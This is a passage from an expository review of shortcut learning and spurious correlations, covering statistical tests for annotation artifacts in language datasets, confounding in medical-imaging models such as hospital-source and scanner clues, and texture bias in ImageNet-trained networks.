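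They also offer a simple model of how biased annotation breaks the rule. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative example, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws again. The writer keeps all the positive examples with "amazing" but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones, so the proportion of positives among them becomes

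½ / ( ½ + ½(1 − *r*) ) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, this is 67%. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the result resembles what people's biases produce, not that people write this way. Collecting more examples leaves the 67% unchanged but makes it easier to distinguish from chance, so more artifacts are detectable in larger datasets.

To detect them, Gardner and colleagues use a *z*-test, which measures how far a word's labels depart from the expected share:

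*z* = ( *p̂* − *p*₀ ) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those examples with a particular label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose a word occurs 400 times in a dataset with three equally common labels, and 45% of its examples are contradictions. The difference from one third is 0.1167, and the square root is 0.02357, so *z* is about 4.95.

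A single word chosen in advance would reach a value this high by chance less than once in two million tries. But SNLI, the first of the large inference datasets, has about 28,000 different words, and testing them all makes it more likely that at least one will reach such a value by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide a 1% error rate among the 28,000 words, which raises the threshold to about 4.96, just above this word's value.

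| Occurrences | Share with one label | *z* | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | 1.57 | No |
| 400 | 45% | 4.95 | No, narrowly |
| 4,000 | 45% | 15.65 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 36% | 5.66 | Yes |

The first three words have the same raw PMI, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used, and the fourth has a lower one. The *z*-test also accounts for how often a word occurs, so it can detect slight biases in common words. In SNLI, "for" and "to" scored highest for the neutral label, and "there" scored highest for entailment. Few people would have suspected these words from reading examples.

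### Words that do bear on the label

Under this rule, a large enough dataset of reviews would fail the *z*-test on "excellent", just as SNLI does on "sleeping", even though "excellent" predicts a favourable review because people use it to praise things.

Gardner and colleagues agree that a system built only to classify film reviews should use such words, but they want to control for them when testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. So although their definition is based only on counts, whether to apply it depends on the purpose.

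Gardner and colleagues also make exceptions. In "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", a program must decide whether "with meatballs" modifies the verb or the noun. When the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", the answer is almost always the noun. They do not count this pattern as an artifact, because English grammar hardly allows any other reading.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that the rule treats as one. A word is *informative* if it helps predict the label. The label is *invariant* to a word if changing the word would not change the label. In "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would not change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would. It is also easy to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but hard to imagine one who uses "amazing" as a criticism.

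| | Word predicts the label | Word does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it can change the label | "delicious" in ordinary reviews | "delicious" if half of all reviews used negation |
| Changing it leaves the label alone | "pizza" if the reviewers like pizza | "pizza" if they have no preference |

Counting is enough to choose the column, but choosing the row takes knowledge of the language. Eisenstein thinks efforts to remove artifacts should concentrate on the bottom-left cell.

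He also shows that a dataset would have to be strange to satisfy the rule. Suppose 90% of favourable reviews use plain praise ("was delicious") and 10% use negated criticism ("wasn't disappointing"). For "delicious" to give no clue to whether a review is favourable, 90% of unfavourable reviews would have to use negated praise ("wasn't delicious"). For "wasn't" to give no clue either, both kinds of review would have to use negation exactly half the time.

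A dataset could contain shortcuts even if every word appeared equally often with each label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of four training phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model could memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" positive. Balancing pairs as well would remove that shortcut, but balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.

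Some words are both sound evidence and part of a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares "Titanic" in a film review with "not" in an inference problem. Replacing "Titanic" with another title is a *counterfactual edit*, which removes one feature and leaves the correct label unchanged. Removing "not" often changes the correct label, so a model has to use the word. The model goes wrong when it treats "not" as sufficient to determine the label, and crowdworkers encouraged this mistake by negating so many premises to write contradictions. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about features like "not" from a model's internal representation, its performance fell significantly.

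### Counterfactual invariance

Eisenstein's second property can also serve as a requirement for models. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model *f* counterfactually invariant to a property *Z* if

*f*( *X*(*z*) ) = *f*( *X*(*z*′) ), for all values *z* and *z*′

where *X*(*z*) is the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. If *Z* is the genre of a film, for example, the predicted star rating should not change when someone replaces the name of a comedy actor with that of a romance actor.

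Nobody can check this directly from a dataset, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what an invariant model's predictions must look like on ordinary data, which depends on what causes what. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. If a common cause links *Z* to the votes, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of *Z*. A reviewer's star rating reflects an opinion that also shapes the text, so the predictions must instead be independent of *Z* among reviews with the same rating.

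The two conditions are generally incompatible, and someone has to know which one applies. In an experiment with product reviews, training a model to satisfy the wrong condition made its predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

The way people select examples can also create a correlation. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict high ratings in the dataset, because the other horror films were left out. They call it "a problem-specific judgement" whether a model may use genre.

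### Information that could settle it

Knowing how people collected the data is often enough to tell a shortcut from a sound clue. The photographers could say when and why they photographed each leaf, and the instructions for SNLI show why a worker might write "not" to produce a contradiction.

Comparing data from different sources can also help tell a shortcut from a sound clue. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions, which suggests that crowdsourcing causes the link. But *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that datasets made with the same annotation procedure often share its biases, so the comparison needs data made with a different procedure. Someone who compared SNLI only with MultiNLI, for example, might have concluded that the link between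 negation and contradiction was stable.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) make this precise for a simplified linear model. They find that the diversity of the sources matters more than their number. In one setting, halving the difference between sources quadruples the data needed. If the spurious features behave identically in every source, even unlimited data may not identify the sound ones.

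An intervention can be more direct. For example, a botanist could infect healthy plants and see whether spots appear. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) intervened on the test problems given to models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms search for the lowest value of a function and use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale of those values unevenly does not affect them. When the test problems were stretched in this way, the share of the variation that one model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching does not alter stayed at 0.45. The intervention showed how much the first model depended on irrelevant information, but anyone who knew the algorithms could have identified that information as irrelevant beforehand.

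### What a person who knows the task can add

This last case suggests that the fourth view limits the first but does not refute it. People who inspect a dataset bring knowledge that the dataset does not contain. Few of them would need a causal model to see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, or that the word "sleeping" does not by itself contradict a sentence. Joshi and colleagues say that domain knowledge is often enough to judge whether a feature is necessary or sufficient. The fourth view does rule out finding shortcuts by statistical search without human judgement.

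Recent methods still depend on such judgement. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist recommending that teams use clinical expertise to flag variables that are unlikely to cause an outcome but may occur with it because of how a hospital works. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method for finding suspicious directions in a model's weights without labels, but a person must still decide whether to remove them.

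Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model for part of the judgement, having it propose patterns that seem unnecessary for the task. For film reviews, however, the patterns that passed their statistical checks were sentiment words, and they say these words predict the label because sentiment is what the task measures.

People may also disagree about why a correlation is a problem. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers and found four main reasons for objecting to a correlation, with some papers giving several.

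| Reason for objecting | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 |
| A person would not use it | 53 |

Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself. Researchers who give different reasons may still agree about particular cases, since all four reasons would count against the copyright tag.

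Reasons for and against calling a feature a shortcut conflict more often when the correlation reflects something real. ImageNet photographs of insects often include flowers, and some researchers call the flowers spurious because they are not part of an insect. But insects visit flowers, and a person might use one to help identify a blurred bee. Someone who found this correlation would still need to know what the classifier was for to decide whether the flowers were a shortcut. If a correlation in medical images depended on which hospital had supplied them, even an experienced doctor might not recognise the problem without records of where the images came from.

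## Could people have seen the clues? Evidence from medical imaging

Hospitals keep at least some of these records, and they employ radiologists, who know what belongs in an X-ray and what a technician has added. Medical imaging is therefore a good test of whether a careful person could have listed a shortcut before anyone trained a model. The answer depends partly on whether the clue was in the records, in plain view in the image, or in patterns that no expert could see.

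### Clues in the records

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and 1.0% of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana. If a training set mixes X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, a model can improve its predictions a lot just by recognising the hospital.

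The usual measure of such a gain is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Take a rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Let *a* be the share of positives that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of negatives that do. The rule ranks a pair correctly if the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, and it produces a tie if both are from the same hospital, so

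AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[ *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ] = ½(1 + *a* − *b*)

This is the same expression as the accuracy of the tag rule on a balanced test set. The counts are as follows.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| Share from Mount Sinai | 91.5% | 20.1% |

The AUC is ½(1 + 0.915 − 0.201), or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set. Anyone with the four counts could have calculated this AUC before training a network.

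The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, because recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one. On X-rays from Indiana, it scored 0.815. Networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays did no better in Indiana, scoring 0.725 and 0.756, so the drop from 0.931 mainly shows that the combined test overstated the network's performance. The Indiana figures are all uncertain because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there.

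To test the cause more directly, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed. The third column below is calculated with the formula above.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same hospitals | Network, Indiana |
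|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital revealed about the label, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana.

The counts could not have shown that a network can recognise the hospital from the pixels. A network trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it could also identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

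Zech and colleagues tested at outside hospitals because they expected some confounding. Even so, they added the rule based on hospital alone only after outside reviewers had read the analysis, and they at first missed another clue within Mount Sinai. Among X-rays from portable scanners, 41.1% of those from the inpatient wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart every time. The team then found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were in reversed colours, with air appearing white. A person can see this reversal without a network's help, but the team noticed it only when they went back and looked through the images.

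Records can cover much more than the hospital's name. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each came with 5 facts about the patient and 14 about how the hospital had handled the scan, including the scanner model, the department and whether the order was a priority. A model that used only the handling records available at the time of the scan predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. A network that used only the X-ray scored 0.78, and adding the X-ray to those records did not improve the predictions.

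To find out how much the network relied on such facts, they tested it on a series of sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures more and more closely.

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC of the network |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar ages and the same balance of sexes | 0.76 |
| Similar in all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Also similar in how the hospital handled the scan | 0.52 |

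The last figure is no better than guessing. This team did suspect the problem in advance, because several of its members had worked on the pneumonia study. They also found a warning sign that required no fracture labels. When they ran the X-rays through a network trained only on everyday photographs, the images clustered by the scanner that took them.

Badgeley and colleagues then repeated the test on data from another hip-fracture model, developed by Gale and colleagues. That model had an AUC of 0.99 on both a random set and a matched one. The data had fewer recorded variables to match on, so the test may have missed some confounder the model relied on. Still, two models for the same diagnosis had very different test results, and a list of likely confounders would not have been enough to predict which one was unsound.

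Developers of many early COVID-19 detectors created the link between source and label themselves, by training on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed this pattern and, for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they built a similar dataset. It combined 408 positive images from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. By the formula above, a classifier that used only the source would have an AUC of 1.

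Networks trained on this dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Anyone who knew where the images came from could have predicted a problem. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most of the published papers took their X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by distinguishing children from adults.

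The trained networks helped to identify the particular clues. Heatmaps drew DeGrave and colleagues' attention to the left and right markers, which differed in style between the sources. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds. But some of the clues were visible without a trained network. The team averaged all the X-rays from each source, and the averages plainly differ in their markers and around their edges.

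Although these researchers knew to look for shortcuts, they wrongly expected to find fewer in a second dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region. Networks trained on it also did well on new X-rays from the same sources and poorly on X-rays from elsewhere. The records gave reason to doubt that expectation, since the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over a different period.

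### Clues that a doctor could see

Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole that they plan to remove. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research on a network that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. When there were markings nearby, the network misclassified several harmless moles as melanomas, and its specificity (the share of harmless moles that it recognised as harmless) fell significantly. A ruler could have the same effect if doctors mostly measure the lesions that worry them. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) list rulers among the visible objects that medical models may rely on.

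Anyone who looked through the photographs would have seen the ink, and a dermatologist could have explained it. The melanoma researchers considered the surgical markings in their own data. They had kept the marked photographs, but thought the ink probably mattered less in their case because every lesion in the dataset needed surgery. They did see a risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious-looking melanomas. Counting the outlines in each group would have shown whether doctors had done this.

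Chest drains are a similar case. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to let the air out. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the obvious tube instead of the pneumothorax, which can be subtle. It might then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, credit Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, among others, with showing that drains affect such classifiers. One pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on X-rays with drains and 0.89 on those without, so it relied partly on drains but still performed fairly well without them.

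Any radiologist could have named chest drains as a clue to pneumothorax before training. Counting them would have been harder, because the NIH dataset labels 14 findings but not drains, so somebody would have had to go through the images. Testing a model at another hospital might not have revealed that it relied on drains, since doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Such a test might also have missed some of the clues in the COVID-19 X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had not been trained on.

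The visible clue can also be another disease. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays that showed none, then ran existing models on the results. Every model tested changed its predictions for diseases other than the one added. For example, adding a lung mass raised the predictions of Ark+, a large general-purpose chest X-ray model, by 20 to 58 percentiles for the other conditions.

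Some of these changes may be correct. For most of the other conditions, radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images that the generator had edited to add that condition. However, when Cooke and colleagues trained a model on both real and edited images, most of the effect disappeared, and the model usually did better on real X-rays from other hospitals.

They call this an underappreciated cause of shortcuts. A developer could have looked for it with very little effort, because counting which diseases occur together requires only the labels.

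### Clues that experts could not see

Many radiologists believed a patient's race was almost impossible to recognise from a medical image. For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists perform at chance on this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

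Gichoya and colleagues tested explanations a doctor might suggest. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Disease may still have played some part, because the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a network on data with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group, although a smaller training set might also explain the drop.

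They also damaged the images to find out where the information was.

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | Over 0.95 |
| Added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Reduced to 4 by 4 pixels | Better than chance |

In another test, the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine detail. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks also did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. No single region or level of detail accounted for the result, and the explanation is still unknown.

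No one could have described this clue in advance. But an inspector could have listed race as a possible confounder, since many datasets record it, and counted how often each group had each disease. The likely mistake would have been to remove race from the list because radiologists could not see it in the images. The experiment shows that a network can learn to identify race from an X-ray when trained to do so, but not that networks trained to find disease use race. Gichoya and colleagues infer that these networks do use it, based on earlier reports that diagnostic models work less well for some groups.

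Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose labels that a knee could hardly reveal, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. *AI Shortcuts Create False Findings in Medical Imaging*, an article in NDNR, a magazine for naturopathic doctors, reports scores of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on how people describe AI, describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

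Predicting an absurd label works a little like a partial-input probe. If the image contains no real sign of the answer, a good score must come from something else. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the model's cues included differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Some of the signal may have been less accidental, because knees differ between men and women, and beer drinking may too.

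The team knew about the problem before starting the study. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had warned of a possible shortcut in X-rays that April, in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*. But the problem was still hard to remove. When the researchers prevented a network from learning one of these clues, it learned another that it had previously ignored. They also found that networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

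Some clues that people cannot see in an image are easy to find in its records. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) built training sets from the breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients, with over 100 recorded features, so that one feature always differed between images with a tumour and images without one. In one set, the images with tumours all came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the images without tumours all came from 3-tesla scanners. People cannot tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla images by eye, but the networks got 99% right on validation images with the same link between scanner and tumour, and only 52–55% on images without it. The networks had labelled all the 1.5-tesla images as tumours and all the 3-tesla images as healthy.

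When Won and colleagues did the same with ethnicity, the networks still got 71–72% right on images without the link. The researchers chose these links on purpose, so the experiment shows what a network can exploit, not how often real datasets contain such links. Even so, the records listed both properties, and only training showed that the magnet was a much bigger problem than ethnicity.

### When the source is obvious but its effect is not

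Developers often try to remove differences between sources by processing all their images the same way. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on three collections of breast X-rays. One came from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. The other two contained only abnormal cases, and one of these was scanned film. The researchers cropped every image to the breast, blacked out the background and any labels or markers, and adjusted the brightness to the same range.

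A simple linear classifier, fitted on top of a network already trained on mammograms without changing that network, identified the source of an image with an average AUC of 0.9998. This test takes little compute, and a developer could run it before training any model to find cancer.

Next, they used the same method to train models to find suspicious screening exams. A model trained only on the Canadian images scored 0.737. Adding abnormal cases from one of the other two collections lowered the score to 0.640 or 0.644, depending on the collection, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. The records gave a reason to expect this drop, which many developers would not have predicted. Every added image was abnormal and came from outside Canada, so a model could learn to treat a foreign source as a sign of disease.

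Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues think that something like this happened, but one of their results counts against it. They also tested the models on sets that included abnormal images from the added collections but only Canadian normal images. Foreign images probably made up most of the abnormal ones, since the Canadian collection has just 149 suspicious exams and one of the others covers 1,775 patients. A model that treated a foreign source as a sign of disease should therefore have scored close to 1 on these sets, but the scores were only 0.648 to 0.653. Another possible explanation is that the added cancers were easier to see, and the models learned to look for obvious ones.

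### Masks and quality checks

Another way to look for clues is a partial-input probe that hides the diseased part of an image. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that also supplied negative images for the second COVID-19 dataset. With the lungs hidden behind a box, a network still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60. Networks trained on whole images also did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

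Some of this is expected, because an enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs and fluid around the lungs may extend beyond the mask. It is harder to explain why a network can recognise pneumonia with the lungs masked out. A developer could have discovered this with a small network before training the full one.

The same test on photographs of the eye seemed reassuring. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors examine the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and compare its size with the size of the hollow in its centre.

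| What the network could see | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

The networks did best with the disc alone and performed close to chance without it, as one would hope. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the images of one class only. For the network trained on discs alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1. They concluded that the size of the disc affects the result, although size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Masking had not revealed this because the clue was in the part of the image they had left visible, a limit that Feng and colleagues had described for language. However, the enlargement also uncovered a ring of tissue that was absent from this network's training images, and the network may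 have responded to the ring rather than to the size of the disc.

A person could have checked for a link between disc size and class before training, because the dataset includes outlines of every disc and comparing the two classes' average sizes takes a few lines of code. The researchers suspected disc size, but they tested it on trained networks.

Developers can also use software to check for clues that experts already know about. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, which processes X-rays before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. Radiologists and data scientists listed the features that might mislead a model. AutoQC looks for these features, removes text and markers, makes images from different manufacturers' machines more alike, and flags images for a person to review. The team developed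 and tested it on data from 39 centres in seven countries.

In tests by Selby and colleagues, AutoQC removed all the text and markers from 88.5% of X-rays, and another 8.9% had none to remove. Removing text before training affects what models learn. When the researchers trained a model on ordinary X-rays to recognise the direction of the beam, its accuracy fell significantly on X-rays with the text removed. Models trained on images without text did well on X-rays with or without it.

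AutoQC also showed that records can mislead inspectors. The field meant to record the view did so for only 56.5% of the X-rays, and in 2.9% of those it would have caused a side view to pass as a frontal one. However, the software caught only 34% of poor-quality images, mostly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. Some of its tools are neural networks that might have learned shortcuts themselves. It also can't look for a clue that nobody has thought of, such as whatever reveals a patient's race.

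Cajas and colleagues search more broadly with ShortKit-ML, which applies many detection methods to the internal representations of a trained model. On two sets of chest X-rays, the methods often disagreed about whether sex, age and race were present. Three of the 13 methods compared also flagged every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut, so a developer who ran only one of those three could not have used the result to tell whether a shortcut existed.

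### What the cases support

The table distinguishes naming the factor behind the shortcut from seeing its trace in the image, either of which a careful person might have done before training.

| Factor | Could someone have named it? | Could an expert see it in the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (pneumonia) | Yes, from records | In part, from the metal tokens |
| Department's scanner (pneumonia) | Yes, from records | Yes |
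| Scanner and handling (hip fracture) | Yes, from records | Unclear |
| Source of the image (COVID-19) | Yes, from records | In part, from markers and posture |
| Skin markings (melanoma) | Yes, from the photographs | Yes |
| Chest drains (pneumothorax) | Yes, from medical knowledge | Yes |
| Disc size (glaucoma) | Yes, from outlines in the dataset | Yes |
| Magnet strength (breast tumours) | Yes, from records | No |
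| Clinical site (knees and beer) | Yes, from records | In part |
| Race (possible confounder) | Yes, where hospitals record it | No |

Someone could have named every factor in the table, including those that no expert could see in the images. This supports the view that the clues were in the data, if "the data" includes the records and the inspector knows some medicine. Looking at the images alone would have been much less reliable.

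The middle column, however, overstates how easily people could have seen the clues, because the right factor is easy to pick out in hindsight. Badgeley and colleagues had 19 facts about each patient and scan, and 15 of them were associated with fractures. Won and colleagues had more than 100 features to consider. An inspector could have listed them all without knowing which would matter most.

The cases are also a biased sample, so ten out of ten is not an estimate of the share of shortcuts that people could anticipate. Most of these researchers set out to look for confounding, and people can test only the factors they have thought of. A shortcut that nobody could have named is therefore less likely to appear in the literature. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed research published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded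 that most machine-learning studies of medical images do not report or test for shortcuts.

Knowing which factor creates a shortcut can be enough to counter it, even when the factor's trace in the images is invisible. Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia in the data, so recognising Mount Sinai no longer helped a network predict the disease. They did not need to know how the network recognised the hospital. This method works only for factors that someone has recorded, and the knee X-rays suggest that a network may then turn to an unrecorded one.

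## Does the dependence come from the data or from the learner? Evidence on texture bias

Most of the medical shortcuts came from the way hospitals collected or handled images. Texture is different because it is a real feature of the object, such as an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. The elephant's shape is visible in the same photographs, so a network could learn to use either. If it relies mostly on texture, the cause might be the photographs, the network's design or the training method. Researchers have been trying to separate these causes since 2018, and they still disagree about how much networks rely on texture.

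Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. Many researchers expected convolutional networks trained on it to recognise objects by shape. On the usual account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine these into a car. People rely mainly on shape, which may explain why they recognise line drawings so easily.

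### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tried silhouettes and outline drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But these pictures look so unlike photographs that this alone might explain the networks' failure. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images whose shape and texture matched different categories.

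They used style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's responses to it resemble its responses to two other pictures in different ways. For example, matching the responses at each position to those for a photograph of a cat preserves the cat's outlines. Matching the overall statistics of the responses, regardless of position, to those for a close-up of elephant skin adds the skin's texture. The result looks like a cat with an elephant's skin.

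The team made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
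| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

To test whether ResNet-50 could learn to use shape instead, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This preserved most of the outlines, but texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design did not force it to classify by texture.

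The repainted pictures also serve as a test set that differs from the ordinary photographs used in training. Under top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 92.9% on new photographs but only 16.4% on repainted pictures. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0% on new repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which it had never trained on.

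### Classifying from small patches

Texture can be a useful clue only if small patches of a photograph predict its label well. Brendel and Bethge (2019) measured how well they do in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their networks, called BagNets, score each patch separately for every class and then average the scores. Averaging discards the positions of the patches, so a BagNet cannot use the overall shape of an object. The largest patches are 33 pixels wide, and each covers about 2% of an image.

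Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on both kinds of picture. The table gives each network's top-5 accuracy on new pictures of the kind it was trained on. Random guessing would get 0.5%.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (whole image) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

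A BagNet is a partial-input probe for images, though it runs more slowly than an ordinary ResNet-50. Local cues were enough to score well on ImageNet, but repainting the images made those cues much less useful.

The most informative patches also revealed particular shortcuts. BagNets often recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold up a tench for the camera. The models recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with T-shirts and websites that also had text.

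Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks work the same way as BagNets by masking well-separated patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the combined effect is exactly the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and more accurate networks. Those networks therefore combined information over longer distances, even though they could have got most labels right without doing so.

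### Crops, colours and training objectives

Stylized-ImageNet changed the photographs. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) instead looked for the causes of texture bias in ordinary ImageNet training.

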